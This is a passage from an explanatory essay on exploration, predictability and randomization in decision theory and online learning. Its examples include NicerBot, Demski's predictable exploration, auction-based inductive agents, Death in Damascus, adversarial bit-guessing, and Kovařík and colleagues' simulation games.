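Opponents can also exploit a predictable move. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that announces a round of cooperation gets 0 from an opponent that defects, and 1 if it announces defection instead, so it learns to defect. Matching pennies is worse because the agent loses whenever the opponent knows which side it will show, and the agent never learns from trying either side that tossing a coin would break even. In a comment, Demski explains that predictable trials of single actions can teach an agent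 what to do when the best play is a definite action, but not when it is a random mix.

### NicerBot

Demski's answer to the second problem is to explore whole policies instead of single actions. In a game where both players move at once, a policy can be a rule that turns the agent's forecast of the other player's move into a probability for each of its own moves. NicerBot, one such rule for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other player cooperating, capped at 1.

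Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates, and suppose NicerBot forecasts it correctly and adds 0.01. With the usual payoffs, a player that never cooperates averages 1.04 points against NicerBot, one with q = 0.5 averages about 2.29, and one that always cooperates gets 3. The player's average rises with q until it peaks at 3.02 when q = 0.99. At that point NicerBot always cooperates and averages 2.97. The addition slightly lowers NicerBot's score here, but it helps when two NicerBots meet. If each only copied the other's probability, both could defect forever. With the addition, each sets its probability slightly above the other's, up to 1, so the only stable result is that both always cooperate.

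If the agent occasionally adopts NicerBot and the other player can see this, the other player should cooperate in those rounds. The agent then learns that NicerBot earns nearly 3 and adopts it in ordinary rounds too.

*Predictable Exploration* acknowledges gaps in this account. The usual opponent built around a logical inductor defects against NicerBot, because it treats NicerBot's probability of cooperating as fixed, and defecting scores higher whatever that probability is. A shrewder opponent might also defect, to hold out for a better outcome. Suppose it cooperates only when the agent tries a version of NicerBot that adds 0.3 instead of 0.01. The opponent can then cooperate 70% of the time and average 3.6 points, while the agent averages 2.1. Since 2.1 is better than the 1 point from mutual defection, the agent would learn the policy the opponent wanted to teach it. One commenter thinks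 this danger is limited, because NicerBot hardly ever cooperates with a player it expects to defect, so an exploiter has to be visibly cooperative much of the time to gain anything.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* criticizes NicerBot for not being a best reply to itself, as the 3.02 points above confirm, and proposes rules that use a single random draw from an accurate forecast of the opponent's move. Its ProbabilisticFairBot plays the move drawn, so it never cooperates more often than its opponent does. A tie-breaking rule makes two copies cooperate every time, and a more complex version also exploits opponents that always cooperate. A commenter objects that real agents have no source of guaranteed forecasts and would have to work out each other's behavior themselves. To do that, they would probably need proofs about each other's programs, which would also let them agree to cooperate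 directly.

### Choosing the policy early

The remaining problem is that an agent can foresee its own schedule, so Demski has it decide in two stages. It first runs its market for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy, with an ordinary exploration step. It then runs the market for much longer and applies the policy to the later prices. The early market can't predict its own exploration, so its prices for untried policies are based on real trials. The exploration is still predictable to anyone who has run a market for longer.

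This would solve both of Garrabrant's examples if the early market is already sensible. In the first, the predictor is the full market, which can predict what the early market will choose, so when the early market tries "always take the five", P is close to 1 and the trial pays about 105. In the second, the early market chooses before the agent has taken the coin into account. It can compare all four policies in the table above and find that taking the five on tails and the ten on heads earns 57.5.

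The method depends on the agent choosing at the right time. If it decides too early, a market with almost no information determines everything that follows, and if it decides too late, its choice is no longer predictable. *Predictable Exploration* recommends choosing at the earliest stage at which the choice can be sensible, but concedes that it is unclear what "sensible" should mean. An early market also can't evaluate every rule for turning market prices into actions, because there are far too many, so the agent would have to pick a few important beliefs and let its policy depend only on those.

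A commenter reached a similar proposal through different reasoning. In this view, ordinary exploration makes the agent's action independent of other people's forecasts of it, even when the agent would benefit if others could predict it, such as when a partner could foresee its cooperation. An agent that openly chooses among policies can decide when to be predictable. It can choose an easily predicted policy for Newcomb's problem and a coin toss for matching pennies, where the opponent then knows about the coin but not how it will land.

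Another comment explains why the two-stage method seems to need a logical inductor. Suppose Omega fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and the agent can think for much longer than Omega. An agent that always stopped thinking early could prove that taking one box earns the million, because Omega would find the same short argument. The difficulty is stopping early here while still thinking longer when that helps. The agent would need a point in its reasoning that Omega could still follow, but at which the agent could already confirm that Omega's proofs were reliable. The bounded version of Löb's theorem makes such a point very unlikely. An inductor probably does have such a point, because it can learn from experience that Omega is reliable.

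Predictable exploration makes trials easier to punish. A troll that wants to blow up the bridge during exploratory crossings can identify them by running the early market, without needing the agent's secret random numbers. The method is meant for predictors that respond to what the agent will do, and doesn't protect against predictors that respond to its reasons for acting.

### Learners that value whole policies

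A learner can also avoid the ratifiability theorem by assigning values to policies rather than actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners come to choose the best of the policies they consider. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average. A learner that tried each of p = 0, 0.5 and 1 for a while would record averages of about 5, 7.5 and 10, and settle on always taking one box.

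The predictor has to know which policy the learner is testing. Suppose the learner secretly tossed a fair coin each round to decide between "always one box" and "always both". A predictor that knew only the overall odds would treat this as a single policy with p = 0.5. The one-box trials would then yield 5 on average and the two-box trials 10, so the learner would again wrongly conclude that taking both boxes is better. The learner can avoid this by keeping each policy long enough for the predictor to detect it, much as the learners that explored in blocks did.

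There are too many policies to try one by one, so Bell and colleagues point to recent methods that learn a function from policies to expected reward. These methods avoid the failures above in principle, though it was unclear how practical they would be. Such a method could try p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, find average rewards of 8 and 8.5, and correctly estimate that p = 1 would earn 10.

The same extrapolation fails with Nozick's predictor, which leaves the box empty for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Because p = 0.9 earns 0.5 and p = 0.99 earns 0.05, p = 1 appears to earn nothing, but it would earn 10. The learner has to try exactly p = 1, and the trial succeeds only if the predictor looks at the policy now in use. A predictor that looked at the whole program, including the part that switches between policies, could still treat the learner as a randomizer. Choosing the trials by a fixed timetable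 would remove the randomness, but they would still be trials.

### Hypotheses that bid for a trial

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe agents that need no randomness to test untried options. In each round, the agent chooses an option and states the reward it expects, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also consults a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The theory sets two conditions:

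1. In the long run, the agent doesn't on average expect more than it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction can meet both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account and bids either the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money. The agent also pays each hypothesis a small allowance so that none is shut out permanently. For example, the i-th hypothesis could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. As with density-zero exploration, each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, while the amount per round shrinks towards zero.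 Over a million rounds, the allowances for all hypotheses total less than 24, and the agent's total overestimate can't exceed that sum.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can work out the result of each auction. If $1,001,000 counts as a reward of 1, the million counts as about 0.999 and the $1,000 as about 0.001. One hypothesis recommends one box, promises 0.999 and always earns that much. A second recommends both boxes and promises 1. To win the auction, it must save up more than 0.999, but when it wins, the predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the hypothesis gets back 0.001. If it is second on the list, its allowances over a million rounds total about 3.6, enough for three tests.

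More generally, suppose some option yields at least L whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent then averages at least L in the long run. This guarantees the million when the predictor foresees each choice. The result is far less useful against Garrabrant's equal-strength predictor, where the guaranteed minimum is only 5 points for taking the five and 10 for taking the ten. The theorem therefore guarantees an average of only 10 points, which is what the agent gets by always taking the ten.

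The theory drops regret as a standard, and another version of Newcomb's problem shows why. If the agent takes one box with probability p, that box is worth ¼ + p/2, and taking both is worth p/4 more. Always taking one box earns 0.75 but leaves a regret of 0.25, since both boxes would have been worth 1. Always taking both leaves no regret but earns 0.25, so a learner that minimized its regret would earn the least possible reward. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can nearly always randomize independently in practice, but they object to a theory of rational choice that depends on their ability to do so.

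A predictor can punish these tests if it has enough computing power to run the auction. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do, so a predictor limited to their resources can't always run it. The troll would find it harder to define which crossings to punish than it does with an ε-greedy learner, since every choice comes from the same auction. But it could still blow up the bridge whenever the winning bidder had a poor record or had paid with its allowance. The hypothesis that recommended crossing would then fail every test, and the agent would be justified in rejecting it.

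Punished tests are also part of the theory's main result about games. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. In their construction, the agents cooperate in most rounds and occasionally use a round for tests. While one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than cooperation yields, the other makes the move that hurts it most. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises nearly 5 points gets 1, and loses credibility. The same method can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each agent more than the 1 point it could guarantee itself, including very lopsided patterns. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and doesn't determine which pattern two agents will reach.

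### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that have no exploration step and treat their own actions as something to predict. Such an agent spreads its belief over "universes", each a complete hypothesis about both what the agent will do and what it will see. Unlike a conventional Bayesian agent, which learns about its surroundings only from what it observes, this agent also learns from its own actions. If it sees itself cooperate, it assigns more probability to universes in which agents like it cooperate.

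The effect is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.45 to a universe where both players cooperate, 0.45 to one where both defect, and 0.1 to one where each tosses a coin. If it cooperates, it can rule out the universe where both defect, and its probability that the other player cooperates rises to 0.95. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.05. It therefore expects 2.85 points from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. An agent that ignored the evidence in its own action would put the probability at 0.5 either way, and would expect 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

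Instead of exploration, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero. It can then calculate what an untaken action would lead to without dividing by zero. The agent can easily meet this requirement by including one universe in which everything happens at random among those it considers possible.

This makes the answer well defined, but not necessarily right. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent gives a probability of 99.9% to universes in which it takes the five and gets $5, and 0.1% to a random universe in which either bill brings $3 on average. Taking the ten would rule out all but the random universe, so the agent values the ten at $3 and takes the five. It is in the same position as MIRI's agent that would blame a cosmic ray for any unusual move. With a different starting belief, it would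 have taken the ten.

The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out. It assumes that the agent initially gave some probability to the true universe, which includes the agent itself and any others predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealized agents that meet this demanding condition. The agent's forecasts, including those of its own actions, then approach the truth along the course that events actually take. The agent above takes the five and gets $5, so its forecasts can be perfect while it remains wrong about the ten. Such agents are certain to reach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs. Reaching an equilibrium in which each agent's choice is actually best requires further conditions.

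These agents have no exploration step for a predictor to find, and Nozick's predictor would fill the box for an agent that had firmly decided to take only that box. An agent that plans far ahead will still try an unfamiliar action if it expects the information to be worth it, and a troll that can read its calculations could punish those attempts. If an agent never finds experiments worthwhile, the troll has nothing to punish, but whether the agent ever crosses the bridge depends on its initial beliefs.

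## When deterministic policies do better, and when they do worse

Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will randomize, so an agent with no exploration step avoids this penalty. Other opponents can exploit an agent that never randomizes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock loses every round to an opponent who notices and throws paper. Once an agent has learned what it can, whether it should keep randomizing depends on what the opponent knows about it and what the opponent wants.

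In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent never has to randomize to act optimally, because the value of an action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it. A policy that mixes an action worth 10 with one worth 5 averages something in between, so the agent can only gain by dropping the worse action. This holds in every state, so there is always a deterministic policy that no other policy can beat. But in some Newcomblike decision processes, as Bell and colleagues point out, every optimal policy randomizes, because an action can lose its value if the agent takes it too often.

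### Death in Damascus

In *Death in Damascus*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) describe a man who meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies only if the book correctly states which city he will be in.

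Bell and colleagues turn the story into a problem with one state. The traveler gets 0 in the same city as Death and 10 in the other city. Death knows the traveler's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveler does. If p is the traveler's probability of going to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 10(1 − p) on average and Damascus is worth 10p. The policy as a whole averages

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

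A traveler with a deterministic policy gets 0. One who goes to Aleppo a quarter of the time averages 3.75, and one who goes there half the time averages 5, the most any policy can earn. Going there half the time would also average 5 if Death always went to the likelier city. If Death foresees the result of the random draw, every policy earns 0.

The small amount of randomness in an exploration step hardly helps. With a deviation probability of δ = 0.01, the traveler averages about 0.2.

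In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed changed the story so that the traveler can pay a small fee to let a coin toss choose the city. Death can't predict how the coin will land. The post *Dicing with death* explains that the coin reduces the chance of dying from about 1 to ½, yet causal decision theory seems to advise against using it. That theory compares actions while treating Death's location as already fixed. A traveler who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city expects a 50% chance of surviving in each, so paying for the coin toss seems to gain nothing.

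With the payoffs above and a fee of 1, a learner could find the best policy by trial and error. If Death foresees every choice the learner makes itself, either city always yields 0, while the coin toss yields 4 on average. Because these values don't depend on how often the learner takes each option, the problem is now an ordinary one, and the best policy is the deterministic one of always paying for the coin toss.

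### Whether learners find the right mixture

Without such a coin, the learner has to produce the right mixture itself. An ε-greedy learner can't, because it always strongly favors one city. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the learner prefers Damascus. Death goes there 99% of the time, so the learner's estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better. The learner then switches, and Death does too. If the estimates are averages of past rewards, the learner ends up spending about half of its time in each city, as a traveler who mixes evenly would. But the learner averages 0.2 a round instead of 5, because Death always knows which city the learner currently prefers.

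A softmax learner can do better, since its probabilities change gradually with its estimates. Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p on average, and Damascus is still worth 10p. Both are worth about 6.67 at p = 2/3, which is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Always going to Aleppo earns 5, and always staying in Damascus earns 0. Bell and colleagues chose the asymmetric version because a softmax learner at a high temperature mixes evenly whatever it has learned.

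In their experiment, the temperature in round n was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. They ran the learner at least 20,000 times for each value of α and counted a run as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. That threshold separates the mixture, where the estimate should be near 6.67, from always going to Aleppo, where it should be near 5. The learner reliably found the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had a distinct kink at α = 0.5, which remained when they ran the learner 510,000 times for each setting just above that value.

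Softmax suggests why fast cooling causes trouble. The learner chooses Aleppo twice as often as Damascus when its estimate for Aleppo is higher by about 0.69 times the temperature. After 5,000 rounds, the temperature is about 0.08 if α = 0.3 but only 0.0002 if α = 1. A single reward can still shift the average for Damascus by about 0.004, which is small compared with 0.08 but twenty times 0.0002, so the fast-cooled learner swings between nearly deterministic policies.

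Learners that fail to find the mixture don't always do so badly. In Bell and colleagues' game of rock-paper-scissors, a loss scores −10 and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. The only ratifiable policy is again an even mix. The ε-greedy learners never reached it, and in five runs, softmax learners with a slowly falling temperature didn't appear to settle either. Bell and colleagues conjecture that they can't, but haven't proved it.

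In this game, however, an even mix is the worst policy. It averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 a round, while a player who always throws rock always ties and gets 0. With ε = 0.01, as in the experiment, an ε-greedy learner averages about −0.09 a round even though it keeps changing its favorite throw. A good forecast helps the learner here because it leads to a tie instead of a large loss, whereas Death uses a good forecast to catch the traveler.

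A good forecast also helps an agent that has to coordinate with a partner. In another of their examples, the agent and a partner who follows the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if their choices differ. Three policies are ratifiable: always *a*, always *b*, and a mixture that takes *a* with probability 1/3. They average 2, 1 and 0.67, and no policy, ratifiable or not, earns less than the mixture.

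### A learner that is wrong every time

A predictable learner can lose every round of a guessing game. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) presents a result that goes back to Thomas Cover's work in 1965, in which a learner guesses a sequence of bits chosen by an opponent. If the opponent can wait for each guess and then announce the opposite bit, the learner is wrong in all 10,000 rounds of a 10,000-round game. Either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" would have been right at least half of the time, so the learner's regret is at least 5,000.

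A deterministic learner can be made to guess every bit wrong, even if the opponent has to write down the whole sequence before the game starts. An opponent with a copy of the learner's program can work out its first guess, write down the opposite, work out what the learner will guess next after seeing that bit, and repeat this for the rest of the sequence.

A learner that randomizes can do far better, provided the opponent has to choose each bit before the learner makes that round's draw. The opponent may know the learner's method and all its earlier draws. Shalev-Shwartz shows that if the learner has a set H of fixed rules to compare itself with, it can keep its average regret over T rounds to at most

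√(0.5 × ln|H| × T),

where |H| is the number of rules. With two rules and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59. The better of the two fixed guesses makes at most 5,000 mistakes, so the learner makes at most about 5,059 on average, compared with 10,000 for the deterministic learner.

A standard way to achieve this is to give each fixed guess a weight. The weights start out equal, and after each round the learner multiplies the weight of the wrong guess by about 0.977. It then draws its next guess with probability proportional to the weights. If 1 has been the right answer in 100 more rounds than 0, the learner guesses 1 about 91% of the time. No learner could do much better, because if the opponent tosses coins, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average, while the better fixed guess makes about 4,960, a regret of about 40.

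The protection from randomizing depends on how random the choices are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction of Individual Sequences* (2015) points out that a program can guess more than half of the bits a person makes up, because people can't produce truly random ones.

A learner can do without randomness if it knows enough about its opponent. Suppose the opponent has to follow one of 1,000 rules, and the learner has the list. Shalev-Shwartz describes a deterministic method that takes a majority vote among the rules that have been right in every round so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long the game lasts.

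Randomness is also unnecessary if the learner can hedge. Suppose it may answer with any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance between its answer and the right bit. Instead of choosing 1 at random with some probability, it can give that probability as its answer. An answer of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 whichever bit the opponent chooses, so the opponent gains nothing by seeing it first. The same guarantee of about 59 then holds for a deterministic learner. An agent that must take one box or both, or go to one city or the other, can't hedge this way.

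### Opponents that know the draws

If the opponent in the guessing game knows how each draw will fall, it can announce the opposite bit every time, and randomizing no longer helps. Randomizing doesn't help against such an opponent in other games either. A randomized algorithm is like a list of deterministic algorithms from which a random seed picks one. An opponent that knows the seed knows which algorithm was picked and can prepare the worst case for it. The randomized algorithm can therefore guarantee only the average of what the algorithms on the list guarantee, and at least one of them guarantees that much by itself.

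Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, proved that the opponent doesn't even need to know the draws in advance. They studied algorithms that must answer requests one at a time, without knowing what the later requests will be. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of c if its cost is never more than c times the opponent's cost, plus a constant. They compared three kinds of opponent:

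- An *oblivious* opponent knows the algorithm's program but must write down all the requests in advance. Its own cost is the lowest possible in hindsight.
- An *adaptive online* opponent sees each answer before it makes the next request, but it must also answer its own requests immediately.
- An *adaptive offline* opponent sees each answer before it makes the next request, and its own cost is the lowest possible in hindsight.

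Suppose a computer's fast memory holds 100 pages of data and a program uses 101. When the program requests the missing page, the computer has to load it and drop another. An opponent can predict which page a deterministic algorithm will drop and request it next, so the algorithm misses on every request. Someone who knew the requests in advance would miss on only about one in a hundred, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 100 times the minimum number of misses. A randomized algorithm can average about 5.2 times the minimum against an oblivious opponent, which doesn't know which page is missing.

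An adaptive offline opponent removes this advantage completely. If a randomized algorithm has a certain ratio against every such opponent, then some deterministic algorithm has the same ratio. The opponent sees only past answers, but that is enough because later requests determine how bad an earlier answer turns out to be. In the memory example, the opponent sees which page the algorithm has dropped and then requests it. In the guessing game, the opponent would similarly announce the bit after seeing the guess.

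To prove the theorem, Ben-David and colleagues treat the problem as a game that the opponent wins if the algorithm's cost ever exceeds the guaranteed ratio. If the opponent had a plan that won whatever the algorithm answered, it would also win whatever the algorithm's random draws were, so no randomized algorithm could guarantee the ratio. If the opponent has no such plan, every request has at least one answer that leaves the opponent without one. A deterministic algorithm can guarantee the ratio by always giving such an answer.

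The proof shows that a good deterministic algorithm exists, but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a computable randomized algorithm has a perfect ratio of 1, while no computable deterministic algorithm has any fixed ratio. A designer might therefore prefer the randomized algorithm because it is the only one available.

Randomizing can help against an adaptive online opponent, but only to a limited extent. If a randomized algorithm has a competitive ratio of c against every opponent of this kind, some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most c², so a randomized ratio of 10 implies a deterministic ratio of at most 100.

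*Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) found that the theorem need not hold for distributed algorithms, which run on several machines at once. But *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) concludes, in line with the theorem, that random choices do not protect a learner from an attacker who sees them before falsifying its rewards.

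### When the ability to randomize hurts its owner

In the cases so far, being able to randomize hasn't hurt an agent facing a hostile opponent. But it can ruin a deal that depends on trust. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, the paper by Kovařík and colleagues in which Alice inspects a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, also describes a robot that wants to borrow money.

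Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. If she refuses, both get nothing. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob get $20,000 each. If the robot defects, it steals the $100,000. Before deciding, Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot. With *mixed-strategy simulation*, she learns the probability that it will cooperate. With *pure-strategy simulation*, she learns which action it will actually take, even if it chooses at random. Without simulation, the robot does best by defecting, so Alice refuses to lend.

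Suppose Alice can see only the probabilities, and Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still lend after seeing this. He can keep lowering the figure until lending no longer benefits her. In thousands of dollars, lending to a robot that cooperates with probability c is worth

20c − 100(1 − c)

to Alice. This is zero at c = 100/120, or about 83.3%. Bob would average about $33,300 with such a robot, compared with $20,000 for one that always cooperates.

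Alice would then pay $2,000 to learn about a loan that gains her nothing on average. She would need the robot to cooperate at least 85% of the time to recover the fee. But Bob has no reason to offer this, because she has already spent the fee by the time she sees the probabilities. Alice therefore stops simulating. Bob then does best with a robot that always defects, so she refuses to lend. In the only equilibrium, Alice doesn't simulate and both get nothing.

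This collapse depends on Alice having to pay a fee to look. If she could look for free and always did, the 83.3% robot could get its loan and Bob would keep nearly all the benefit.

Both players do better if Alice can predict the robot's random draws. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) had already analyzed this kind of simulation. With the payoffs above, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends a cooperating robot 98% of the time and a defecting one 2% of the time, while Alice simulates the robot 80% of the time and otherwise lends without simulating.

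Neither Alice nor Bob has a reason to change strategy. A 2% risk of losing $100,000 costs Alice an average of $2,000, the same as a simulation. A defecting robot steals $100,000 in the 20% of cases when Alice doesn't simulate it, so it averages $20,000, the same as a cooperating robot. Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000. In the 2023 paper's example, the profit is $50,000, the robot can steal $150,000, and a simulation costs $7,000. The robot defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times in six, so Alice averages $16,250 and Bob $25,000.

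A lower fee makes Bob send a defecting robot less often, only 1% of the time at a fee of $1,000. Alice still simulates 80% of the time, because that figure depends only on Bob's payoffs. This equilibrium isn't guaranteed. If Bob's robots defect at least 90% of the time, a $2,000 simulation isn't worth buying, and Alice refuses to lend as before. The analysis also assumes that the robot can't recognize a simulation and behave better during it.

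If everyone knew that Bob could build only deterministic robots, he could achieve the same result without letting Alice foresee any draws. Even if he picked the robot at random, Alice could predict what it would do from its probabilities, as she could with the robots that threw only rock, paper or scissors. Bob is therefore $20,000 worse off because he can put an unpredictable draw *inside* the robot.

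### Partial trust

Alice can rescue some of the benefit even if she sees only probabilities, provided she has a safer way to lend. In an extended version of the game, she can trust the robot partially, for example by registering the business in a country with higher taxes but more secure banks. The robot can't tell how far she trusts it. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| Alice's choice | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
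|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| No loan | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob can again make his robot less cooperative, but he now has to stop sooner. Alice prefers full trust to partial trust as long as

20c − 100(1 − c) ≥ 10c − 25(1 − c),

which means that c must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper gives 88.3% and prints a formula for it that comes to 7.5, with 20 − 10 as the denominator where 85 belongs.) At this point, Bob averages about $29,400 if Alice trusts the robot fully. If c falls any lower, she switches to partial trust, and he can't get more than about $14,300 from a robot that she still trusts partially after inspecting it.

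Bob therefore stops while Alice still expects about $5,900 from the loan, so simulation can be worth paying for. In one equilibrium with a $2,000 fee, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise lends on partial trust. She averages about $3,400 and he averages about $17,200.

| What Alice can learn | Alice | Bob |
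|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| The robot's probabilities | $0 | $0 |
| The robot's probabilities, with partial trust available | $3,400 | $17,200 |
| The robot's actual choice | $17,600 | $20,000 |

Seeing the probabilities can also help if the players have to agree on one of several projects. In another example from the 2024 paper, Bob's robot usually joins the project Alice prefers but sometimes joins the one Bob prefers. This gives Alice a reason to simulate it about half the time, since they would otherwise risk choosing different projects. Without simulation, both players would stay out and do worse.

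The arrangement is fragile, and it works only if Bob would lose heavily when Alice pulled out of a project. If Bob's robot joined his favorite project more often, Alice would start simulating every time. Bob would then always choose his favorite, so Alice would learn nothing from simulating and would stop. Both would then go back to staying out.

In other games, seeing only the probabilities never helps both players. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for every game in which the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own. Bob can then design the robot's responses so that Alice gains no more by simulating than she could have secured without it, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation.

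### When privacy helps both sides

Foreseeable draws helped Alice and Bob in the loan game, but they do harm if cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose Bob has to keep his profit from a successful deal in a password-protected account, and Alice can try to guess the password. The 2024 paper's version has three possible passwords. If the account holds $20,000, a correct guess is worth $21,000 to Alice, including $1,000 for the satisfaction, and a wrong guess costs her $42,000 in punishment.

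If Bob draws the password at random and Alice can see only the probabilities, she would lose $21,000 on average by guessing, so she leaves the account alone. If she can foresee his draw, she guesses correctly every time. Bob expects this, so he avoids the deal.

Kovařík and colleagues combine this password problem with the partial-trust game and let either player stay out, which costs both players $200,000. If Alice can foresee Bob's draws for less than $100, Bob stays out at least 90% of the time, and both are far worse off than they would be without simulation. If Alice can see only the probabilities, the password stays safe and both can profit from partial trust.

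### Which policy suits which opponent

The table lists the main cases. The last column compares what the agent gets from the better kind of policy with what it gets from the other kind. Where neither is better, the column gives the result for both.

| What the opponent knows | What the opponent wants or does | Better policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | Pays the same whatever the agent's habits (five-and-ten problem, ε = 0.1) | Deterministic, after learning | $10 against $9.75 |
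| The probabilities | Rewards the agent for being likely to take one box (proportional predictor, δ = 0.01) | Deterministic | $1,000,000 against $990,010 |
| Whether the agent randomizes | Penalizes any randomizing (Nozick's rule, δ = 0.01) | Deterministic | $1,000,000 against $10 |
| The probabilities | Acts only on the likelier choice (majority predictor, two-coin player) | Random, but mostly one box | $1,000,250 against $1,000,000 |
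| The probabilities | Wants to make the same choice as the agent (coordination) | Deterministic | 2 against 0.67 |
| The probabilities | Wants to catch the agent (Death in Damascus) | Random, evenly mixed | 5 against 0 |
| The draw in advance | Wants to catch the agent | Neither | 0 |
| The program and past draws, but not the current one | Wants every guess to be wrong (10,000 rounds) | Random | Regret of at most 59 against at least 5,000 |
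| Each guess before choosing the bit | Wants every guess to be wrong (10,000 rounds) | Neither | Regret of at least 5,000 |
| The probabilities, for a fee | Lends only to a robot it can trust | Deterministic robots | $20,000 against $0 for Bob |
| The probabilities | Would steal the profit if it could guess a password | Random password | Thief loses $21,000 a guess against gaining $21,000 |
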